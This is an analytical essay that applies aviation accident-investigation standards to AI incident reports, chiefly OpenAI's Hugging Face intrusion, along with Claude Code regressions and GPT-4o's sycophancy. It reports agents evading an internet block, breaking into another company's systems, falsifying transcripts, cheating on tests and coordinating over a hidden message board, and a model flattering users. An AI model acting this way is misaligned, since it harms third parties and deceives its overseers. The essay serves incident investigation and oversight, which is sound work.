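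Responders to a computer intrusion face a similar conflict, because stopping an intruder can mean deleting or rebuilding the systems that hold the evidence. OpenAI kept the old storage when it rebuilt its software store in July. METR and Redwood nevertheless saw no message-board activity from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps in that period, but they could not check this.

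Flight recorders make investigators less dependent on wreckage and memory. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, while the cockpit voice recorder captures speech and other sounds. Both are built to survive a crash, and beacons help searchers find them under water. The use of recorders first appears in Annex 13's amendment history in 1975, and amendments in 1994 and 2001 strengthened the rules and added guidance on reading the data.

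The factual part of the report has to give the type and condition of the flight recorders and the length of the recording. If investigators could not recover the data, they explain why. If a recorder was faulty or did not meet the rules, they note that and, where applicable, how it affected the investigation.

A working recorder can still lose evidence that investigators need. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, investigators had no cockpit audio of the event because the recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and had overwritten it.

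The NTSB's public docket lets outsiders see much of the evidence. *Records from accident investigations*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agency to put the investigators' factual reports online, along with the documents and exhibits it considers pertinent. This section refers to compiling the docket when the investigation is complete, but another section, *Public docket*, requires the agency to set it up after the accident and add material as it becomes available.

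The NTSB can open a docket well before it publishes the final report. The NTSB (2023) opened one on a seaplane crash in Mutiny Bay, Washington, three days before the first anniversary of the accident, while the investigation was still going on. The docket held more than 500 pages, including maintenance records, witness statements, laboratory examinations and interview transcripts.

The material that the NTSB's own investigators put in a docket is purely factual, but the regulations also require the docket to include the findings that the parties propose. A reader may therefore find competing interpretations next to the evidence, although the NTSB describes these dockets as purely factual. Public briefings are more restricted. The NTSB releases only facts at them, and the parties agree to leave public statements about the investigation to the agency (NTSB, 2024).

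OpenAI's report has no equivalent of the docket, because the company published it without the transcripts, system logs or interview records it drew on. METR and Redwood read many of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but the public has only the extracts and summaries in their report.

### What developers should keep

An investigator cannot ask for records that a developer never made or has already deleted. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out which records an investigation would need. They began with three kinds of cause:

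- **System factors** come from the agent's development, such as its training data or the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request or a malicious web page.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

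They then matched these causes to the evidence that could reveal them. A user's prompt, for example, helps to identify contextual factors, while records of the model's reasoning and actions can help with all three kinds. The result is a list of what to publish in an incident report and what to keep for investigators:

| Category | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
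| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with sensitive information removed | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Public documentation, the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Training details, test results and a log of changes, plus a way to give investigators secure access to the model |
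| Tool information | Each tool's version, what it lets the agent do and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access, and any errors |

By this standard, OpenAI's report is weakest on activity logs and the exact version of the main model. It is stronger on tools, because it explains in detail how the agents used the software store.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have exposed confidential data. Public notices described the flaw, but not in enough detail to establish why the assistant had followed a malicious instruction, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's repair had fixed the cause.

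Keeping everything indefinitely would be expensive and would threaten users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers can extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage for riskier uses. They cite the example of Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

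The Hugging Face incident shows why keeping records of internal tests for 30 days may be too short. In OpenAI's account, the first attempt to get round the internet block was on 8 May, 72 days before the alert that led the company to stop the tests. A 30-day limit would have erased the record of that attempt before anyone knew it mattered. OpenAI evidently kept some records for longer, because its table of events goes back to April.

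Some evidence disappears even sooner. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on reporting agent incidents, stresses the agent's context, all the text and data available to the model at a given moment. Manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during a run, so developers have to record it as the agent works. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that a company using someone else's model may not be able to see all of this context, and that logging it can expose personal data even after attempts to anonymise it.

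### Flight recorders for agents

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, an "ethical black box" that would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal state. Recorders for AI agents must also guard against tampering, because an agent with enough access to a computer may be able to alter its own record.

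*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes one such recorder, starts from the principle that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a log that would reveal any later changes to it, and notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for automatic event recording in high-risk AI systems. The log was tested mostly on artificial workloads, with only five real agent runs. The exercises meant to show its usefulness to investigators used simulated failures and had no independent investigators, so they do not show how much it would help after a real incident.

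*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's own account of what it did and why with a record of its actions in the same run, captured by separate software. A further program scores how well the two match. Accident investigators similarly compare a pilot's recollection with the recorded data. The comparison can reveal a false account of an action, but the stated reason is harder to check. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output.

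### The locked model and the transcripts

Outside investigators could not use the most important piece of evidence, the main model, because OpenAI had secured it so thoroughly. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down and had locked away the files needed to run them, although staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July. METR and Redwood began their first visit that evening. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access after the incident.

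Accident investigators take wreckage apart and test its components. Access to the model was restricted after it broke into another company's systems, which was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR and Redwood could only study what the model had already done. They could not run it again with different instructions, or without the impossible tasks, to see whether its behaviour changed, so they had to infer the influence of these conditions from the transcripts.

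The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for deeper tests and is interested in experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour. Such experiments would require far more than permission to question the finished model. For simpler tests, Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access programmes, in which investigators could work at the developer's premises with the same model version and settings. OpenAI put the model in restricted storage, so supervised tests of this kind may still be possible.

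METR and Redwood estimated that agents had falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, and many others were incomplete. To find out how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

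The transcripts also did not record when each action happened, only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it did not have the time and computing power to reconstruct the exact times. METR and Redwood estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the material, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The AI made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one.

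## Analysis and findings

ICAO requires investigators to base their analysis only on the facts already recorded. The numbered findings that follow cover all the significant conditions and events in the accident sequence, not only the causes.

### From fact to finding

Readers can trace a finding back to the evidence only if the analysis includes the reasoning that connects them. ICAO therefore expects investigators to test each possible explanation against the evidence and explain why they reject any. Investigators must also address contradictory evidence openly and make clear when a hypothesis is only an opinion.

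A finding should be exactly as certain as the analysis behind it. If investigators conclude in the analysis that something was likely, they have to use the word "likely" in the finding too. If they could not settle a question, they can record that as a finding. ICAO gives the example of an accident in which investigators could not establish which of the two pilots was flying.

The NTSB's report on the Washington collision applies these rules to the workload in the control tower. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, although the tower could have staffed the two positions separately. In the 20 minutes before the collision, he was responsible for seven to twelve aircraft at a time. He told investigators that he felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. In the last two minutes, he and the aircraft on his frequency exchanged 29 radio transmissions.

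In the analysis, the NTSB cites research showing that controllers' attention follows the aircraft they are talking to, and explains that a heavy workload makes it harder to keep track of the rest. It also notes that with separate staffing, one controller would have had seven airplanes and another five helicopters about 90 seconds before the collision.

Three findings follow from this reasoning. Finding 16 is that combining the positions increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance. Finding 17 is that the helicopter crew "might have received" a more timely and effective warning if the positions had been separate. Finding 18 is that the positions should have been separate, given the traffic. In the analysis, earlier detection of the conflict is only a possibility, so finding 17 correctly has "might" rather than "would".

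The NTSB makes this chain easy to follow by introducing each result in the analysis with the words "The NTSB concludes that" and repeating the statement almost word for word in the numbered list of findings. The list has 76 entries because it also includes two findings that the board had already issued with its urgent recommendations in March 2025.

### Findings that rule something out

Investigators also record the factors they examined in detail and ruled out. Brice Banning, who led the Washington investigation, presented these to the board as "exclusionary findings" in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Banning, 2026). Most of the first fifteen findings in the NTSB's report are exclusionary, covering the qualifications, health and rest of the crews and controllers, the condition of both aircraft, the weather and the airport's emergency response.

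Three examples show how exact these findings can be:

- **Staffing (findings 10 and 11).** The tower had fewer staff than its target, but enough people were on duty that night. A staff shortage was not the reason for combining the two positions.
- **Position broadcasts (finding 55).** The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through a system called ADS-B Out. This did not contribute to the accident, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcasts.
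- **Alcohol and drugs (finding 49).** The NTSB found no evidence that the two controllers or their supervisor were under the influence. It added that the evidence was substantially limited, because nobody had tested them for alcohol and the drug tests came late.

The NTSB's analysis points to how the supervisor used the available staff, not to a shortage of controllers. This finding matters because a shortage would be an obvious explanation, and hiring the obvious remedy. The NTSB also made recommendations about the missing broadcasts, which were a hazard even though they played no part in this accident.

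An exclusion applies only to what its wording covers. Finding 8 rules out failures in the helicopter's structure, rotors, flight controls and engines, but not errors in its altimeter. In finding 31, the NTSB concludes that the altimeter probably showed the crew an altitude about 100 feet too low, because several small errors within permitted limits had added up. The NTSB also found that the supervisor was unlikely to have been fatigued, but that his alertness was probably reduced after more than two hours in the role without a break. These findings are compatible because the NTSB uses "fatigue" only for the effects of too little sleep, a disrupted body clock or a long time awake.

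### How investigators judge whether a factor contributed

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, found surprisingly little guidance on how to judge whether a factor had contributed to an accident. It developed its own method, which the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) describes. Investigators put each possible factor through up to three tests:

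1. **Existence:** Was the factor really present? Investigators look for direct measurements, and for the factor's usual sources and effects. Evidence of fatigue could include a short night's sleep or a witness who saw the pilot yawning.
2. **Influence:** Did the factor affect the accident, or another factor that had contributed to it?
3. **Importance:** If investigators cannot show that the factor had an influence this time, is it still worth analysing for the sake of future safety?

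A factor that passes the tests for existence and influence is a contributing factor. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* currently calls a factor that passes the tests for existence and importance, but not influence, an "other factor that increased risk". These include factors that probably had no influence and factors for which the evidence was too weak to decide.

The influence test is the hardest, and the ATSB gives investigators a list of questions for it. Investigators ask whether the factor was present at the right time and place, since smoke in the cabin does not prove there was smoke in the cockpit. They also ask whether the factor was strong enough to matter, whether the problem eased when the factor went away, whether anything would have counteracted the factor, whether another explanation fits the evidence as well, and whether the problem would probably have happened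 anyway.

The ATSB's investigation of a Boeing 747 accident at Bangkok in 1999 shows the difference between the categories. Heavy rain on the approach and weaknesses in the airline's training for wet runways contributed to the accident. The captain was probably moderately tired, but the ATSB did not consider this a contributing factor. It did not consider the runway's lack of grooves a contributing factor either, but treated it as a safety issue because it could affect future landings.

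To check their reasoning, investigators fill in an evidence table for every key finding. The table lists each item of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. Investigators must include all contrary evidence and note any evidence they would have expected to find but did not. The tables stay internal, but according to the ATSB's *About investigation reports*, the published report has a section outlining how the evidence justifies the findings.

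The standard of proof is "probably", which the ATSB defines as a likelihood of more than 66 per cent. It took the figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigned percentages to words such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The standard lies between the two main legal ones, "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The percentages are a guide to judgement, because investigators can rarely calculate a probability. The ATSB also warns against calling something "unlikely" when there is too little evidence to tell. In that case, the report should state that investigators could not determine the answer.

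The ATSB applies its standard to each link in a causal chain rather than to the whole chain. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that poor training led to a pilot's error, and a 70 per cent chance that the error led to the accident. Both links meet the standard, but if they are independent and training could have affected the accident in no other way, the chance that it did so is only 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7). The ATSB accepts this because its purpose is to find hazards, and some of the most important are far removed from the accident.

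After a fatal crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005, Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, objected to the ATSB's model and standard of proof (AeroSafety World, 2008). The regulator also doubted that the public could follow such complex explanations in a one-page press release or a few seconds of broadcast news. The ATSB replied that better communication would reduce misunderstandings, and planned to state in its reports that a contributing factor is not the same as a legal cause. The regulator's concern was still reasonable, because a reader who sees a distant factor listed as "contributing" may well assume that the accident would probably not have happened without it, which the ATSB has not shown.

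### Claude Code: three changes behind one set of complaints

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the tool had become worse, but they described very different problems. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three separate changes:

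| What Anthropic changed | Period | Models affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowered the default reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before answering) from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Slightly lower intelligence in Anthropic's tests, with much shorter delays for most tasks |
| It cleared the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated this at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, with no measurement |
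| It told the model to keep its answers short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus models |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users' symptoms depended on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. The article says the three changes overlapped, but by Anthropic's dates only the first two did, from 26 March to 7 April. Between 10 and 16 April none of them was in effect, except perhaps for users who had not yet installed the repaired version.

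Each problem got past Anthropic's checks for a different reason. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, as a trade-off it later judged to be wrong. Its tests had shown a small loss of intelligence, and it expected users who wanted more to change the setting, but most kept the default.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks, but its evaluations in that period showed no decline.

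Anthropic also used different methods to separate the three effects. For the brief answers, engineers removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and measured the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation, from a broader set than they had used before, showed the 3% drop. They found the bug in the code and could explain how it made the model forget its earlier reasoning. For the reasoning effort, they relied mainly on what users told them.

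All three changes clearly meet the ATSB's test for existence, but the evidence that they meet its test for influence varies in strength. It is strongest for the bug, because its mechanism fits the symptoms. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, and appropriately presents this as a belief.

Ablation directly tests what would have happened without the instruction, but the result is hard to interpret. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, say whether 3% means percentage points, or give the normal variation between runs. A drop in one of many evaluations could also be partly due to chance. In the post's summary, Anthropic blames the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes", but in the detailed account it singles out the instruction.

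The post gives no daily count of complaints, which would have helped to test Anthropic's explanation. A sharp fall between 10 and 16 April, followed by a rise, would support it; otherwise, a fourth cause might be missing. Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that the systems that run the models were not at fault, but the post gives no evidence for this. Fortune quoted a user who appreciated the post-mortem but doubted that it covered every issue, and there is too little published evidence to tell whether it did.

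### Lessons in place of findings

OpenAI presents the results of its Hugging Face investigation as "lessons" under lettered headings, with no numbered findings. Some report what the company found, such as an increase in cheating during the training runs behind the main model. Others are advice to all organisations, such as preparing for attacks by groups of agents. Readers have to work out which statements the investigation established.

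OpenAI also makes some analytic claims without giving the data behind them. It states twice in the report that break-ins fell more than a hundredfold under production settings, but omits the original rate, the number of runs and a margin of error. A fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent and one from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent are both hundredfold, but the first would leave far more risk. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary in only one of the two passages, whereas ICAO's rule on certainty would require that qualifier in both.

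OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It does not describe how it tested this or how many false alarms the system produces. Even if the claim is right, an earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

METR and Redwood also answer their seven agreed questions without numbered findings, but they are much clearer about what each statement is based on. For example, they warn that the AI they used to sort the agents' messages could not reliably distinguish two kinds of activity, so they combined the two in a chart. They also say they do not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside their remit, so their work does not confirm the hundredfold reduction.

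The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its lessons on alignment, OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored, not in stealing the answers. The explanations may be partly compatible, since both involve cheating, but they could lead to different fixes, such as protecting the answers or changing what agents can learn about the scoring. In an aviation report, investigators would set out both hypotheses, weigh the evidence for each and explain why they rejected either one. OpenAI's alignment section does not discuss METR and Redwood's explanation, although the company had commented on their draft.

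### One point rewritten as fact, analysis and finding

OpenAI's account of the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym has better support, because it includes figures. OpenAI concludes that these difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading agents to probe their test environment and eventually find the message board. In the form of an accident report, the same point could read:

> **Factual information.** ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model has solved 198 of them (22 per cent). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among these 198. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to use the board. Outside investigators could not rerun the main model without the unsolved tasks. **Analysis.** If difficulty had made no difference, unsolved tasks would have made up about 22 per cent of those discussed. The much higher share suggests that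 failure to solve a task encouraged agents to use the board. Agents with unsolved tasks may also have worked for longer and so had more time to find the board. The available data are not enough to separate these explanations. **Finding 1.** The unsolved tasks probably contributed to the agents' use of the message board. **Finding 2.** The investigation did not establish how many of the unsolved tasks were impossible, or whether agents would have used the board without them.

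The 198 unsolved tasks account for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, and the 700 solved tasks for the other 7 per cent. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

The rewritten version is more cautious than OpenAI's. The figures show which tasks agents discussed once the agents were on the board, but not what first led them to probe their environment, so Finding 1 covers only the use of the board and includes the word "probably". Finding 2 identifies what a later investigation would need to test. OpenAI could support its broader claim by publishing how often agents with solvable tasks probed the environment, and how often agents whose tasks no model had solved did.

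## Probable cause and contributing factors

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB identifies the findings that explain an accident, and it usually lists contributing factors as well. Safety researchers have argued for decades about whether a board should write such a statement.

### What the terms mean

Congress requires the NTSB to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of every civil aviation accident, as Homendy (2026) explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The word "probable" allows for incomplete evidence. The term is unrelated to the "probable cause" that US police need for an arrest.

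Under Annex 13, a report should give the "causes and/or contributing factors" of an accident. The Annex defines a cause as an action, omission, event or condition, or a combination of these, that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. According to notes on both definitions, naming a cause or factor does not assign fault or liability. The ATSB avoids the word "cause" in its conclusions and lists contributing factors, while Canada's transport safety board puts causes and contributing factors under one heading.

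Several other terms are easy to confuse with these. Suppose a mechanic at the end of a double shift leaves a bolt loose, and an engine later fails:

- **Probable cause** could be the loose bolt, the mechanic's mistake or the airline's scheduling, depending on how far back the board traces the failure.
- **A contributing factor** could be poor lighting in the hangar, if better lighting would have made the mistake less likely.
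- **Root cause** is a term from engineering and management for the deepest cause in a chain, the one whose removal should prevent a repeat. Here it might be the work schedule, the budget behind the schedule or the rules on working hours. Nobody has settled where such a chain ends.
- **Legal cause** is the link a court requires between someone's conduct and the harm before it holds that person liable. Courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable, which investigators do not have to decide.
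- **Fault** is a failure to meet a duty or standard. A mechanic who correctly followed a badly written manual may have caused the engine failure without being at fault.

### The argument over a single probable cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to treating an accident as a chain of events. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that investigators who work backwards along a chain have to stop somewhere, and that where they stop is partly arbitrary. They may stop at a familiar kind of failure, at one they know how to fix, or when they run out of information. Leveson treats accidents as failures to control hazards. Her method has investigators examine each level of control, from the crew to the company and the regulator, and ask why it did not work.

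Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that investigators construct causes rather than find them. A mistake looks obvious to anyone who knows how the flight ended. Dekker wants investigators to work out why it made sense to the person at the time, and to treat human error as a symptom of deeper problems.

Both criticisms apply especially to the last person who could have prevented an accident. That person's actions are close to the event and often well recorded, which makes them a convenient place to stop tracing causes. After an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people, Colombian investigators listed four probable causes, all concerning the crew's planning, decisions or awareness. When the crew selected a direct course, the flight computer had removed the intermediate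 route points from the display, but the investigators listed this design only as a contributing factor.

Automation can make the problem worse. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they did not fully control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

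The main argument for a probable cause statement is that the board has to tell Congress, regulators and companies which factors it thinks mattered most, and its members have to defend that ranking in a public vote. If a report lists twenty factors without ranking them, each organisation it names can blame the others. A definite statement is also easier to challenge. Parties can petition the NTSB to reconsider a probable cause if they have new evidence or can show that the board made an error.

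The NTSB can reach a definite finding without choosing a single cause or stopping at the last human act. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a report by the policy research organisation RAND, advised the NTSB to replace one-line statements of probable cause with fuller ones, because a modern air accident rarely has a single cause. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2024, the NTSB determined that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. In its probable cause statement, it traced the accident back to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

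### How the Washington statement is built

The probable cause statement for the Washington collision is more than 300 words long. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* calls it lengthy and notes that it attributes the accident to multiple causes. The NTSB arranged these causes in three levels:

| Level | What the NTSB included |
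|---|---|
| Probable cause | The FAA placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, did not regularly review routes and data, and did not act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision near the airport. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation, in which pilots or controllers keep aircraft apart by sight. |
| "Also causal" and "additional causal factors" | The helicopter crew did not keep effective visual separation. The tower team lost awareness of the situation under a high workload, and had no process for assessing risks as they arose. The Army did not make sure its pilots knew about altimeter errors. |
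| Contributing factors | Collision alerts in both aircraft had technical limits. The airport's arrival rate was unsustainable. The Army lacked a complete safety management system. The FAA did not implement earlier NTSB recommendations or fully use its own safety management system. The FAA, aircraft operators and others did not share and analyse data effectively. |

The people on duty that night appear only at the second level, after the organisations that designed and oversaw the airspace. This order is almost the reverse of the Cali report's. The statement also fits Leveson's approach fairly well, because it covers the crew, the tower, the Army and the regulator.

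The levels are not entirely clear, because the statement does not explain how a probable cause differs from a factor that was "also causal". The FAA's failure to act on recommendations appears in the probable cause, where it concerns the risk of a collision near this airport, and again among the contributing factors, where it covers earlier NTSB recommendations more generally, including one on cockpit equipment. A reader could reasonably ask why the board ranked the two so differently.

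Even so, the board takes a position in the statement by putting the helicopter route first. A reader who remembers only the opening words will know that the FAA had created a hazard before either crew took off.

### The Tempe crash

The NTSB has already written a probable cause statement for a crash involving a system that relied on machine learning. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, an automated driving system controlled the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

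The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's report, adopted in November 2019, explains that the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". After each change, it treated her as a new object and ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

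About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second then, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

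The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB then listed two groups of contributing factors:

- **Uber's safety management.** The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its operators and no adequate way to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB described all three as consequences of an inadequate safety culture.
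- **The pedestrian and the state.** The pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's transport department had insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The NTSB tied "safety culture", a term that can be vague, to specific evidence. It defined the term as the values, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety, then compared Uber's practice with the four parts of a safety management system: policy, risk management, assurance (checking that controls work) and promotion (training and communication).

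Uber's test group had no safety division, and its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite lacking experience in safety management. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference, without fully replacing their functions.

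The NTSB found no evidence that drugs had impaired the operator and ruled them out as a factor. But Uber had never tested her for drugs, despite its own policy, and the board treated this as further evidence of a weak safety culture.

The Tempe statement still follows the pattern that Dekker criticises, because it puts the last human act, the operator's distraction by a phone, before the company's decisions. The findings include the software's failure to identify the pedestrian and a design that held back braking, but the statement covers these only indirectly, as inadequate risk assessment.

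The report contains evidence that different technical choices could have prevented the death. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber had made several changes to the software at once, so the simulation does not isolate the one that made the difference. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. With its factory braking system on, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

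Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement objecting to the word "accident". He considered everything about the crash predictable except its exact time and place. He also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, for relying on voluntary guidance. The board found NHTSA's process for assessing such tests inadequate but did not name the agency in its probable cause statement.

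### Automated driving since Tempe

In March 2026 the NTSB again cited overreliance on automation as a contributing factor, this time in two fatal crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary car. The NTSB addressed recommendations to the Department of Transportation and NHTSA as well as to Ford.

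Driverless cars pose a new problem for investigators, who cannot trace a failure to someone in the driver's seat. In April, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) listed two open cases, both involving the robotaxi company Waymo. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars passed a school bus loading students in Austin, Texas. On 23 January, another struck a nine-year-old crossing a road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. In June, the agency opened an investigation into a fatal Tesla crash in Texas, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*.

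School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times during the school year. The NTSB notes that in December 2025 Waymo told NHTSA it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January case came about a month later, so the update may not have removed every cause or may not have reached every car. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This regulatory inquiry is separate from the NTSB's search for a probable cause.

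### Several causes behind a flattering model

AI developers also have to explain failures with several causes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

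The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

During training, a model receives reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely in future. OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes in the update had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

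OpenAI also described how the update had passed its checks. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release. It chose to release the update based on the positive measurements despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

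OpenAI's post-mortem is a good account of contributing factors because it covers the training, the missing test and the management decision. Its evidence for the training explanation is weaker. Withdrawing the whole update restored the earlier behaviour, which suggests that something in the update was responsible but doesn't show which part. OpenAI could have tested the new reward signal's role by training versions without it, but the post-mortem includes no such results.

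### A "rare and unexpected confluence"

In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three elements it names are impossible tasks in the test, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goal. OpenAI is right to list several elements, because no single one explains the incident, but the report gives much less support for calling their combination rare.

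None of the three factors was unusual. The test contained many tasks that no model had solved. During training in May, agents had also met tasks they could not complete, and OpenAI concedes that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. The company had trained the main model to be persistent. The message board had existed in one form or another since May.

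The elements were also connected. An agent that does not give up on an impossible task has more time to look for other routes, and more chance of finding the board. Once it posts there, other agents can find its messages. Conditions that lead to one another like this coincide far more often than independent ones. If three independent conditions each occur one time in ten, all three will occur together one time in a thousand.

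Earlier events also suggest that "rare" is not a fair description of the conditions that led to the July intrusion, though it may be a fair description of the outcome. Agents had got past their restrictions several times between May and early July. Agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, though OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. The July intrusion was still exceptional in its scale and effects, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of its kind.

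The three elements also leave out every decision that OpenAI's staff made, including those to switch off safeguards, let the test continue after the 27 June alert and restart cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI describes these decisions elsewhere in its report, and the sentence comes from a section about the models' behaviour. But it is the closest thing in the report to an overall statement of cause, and readers are likely to take it as one.

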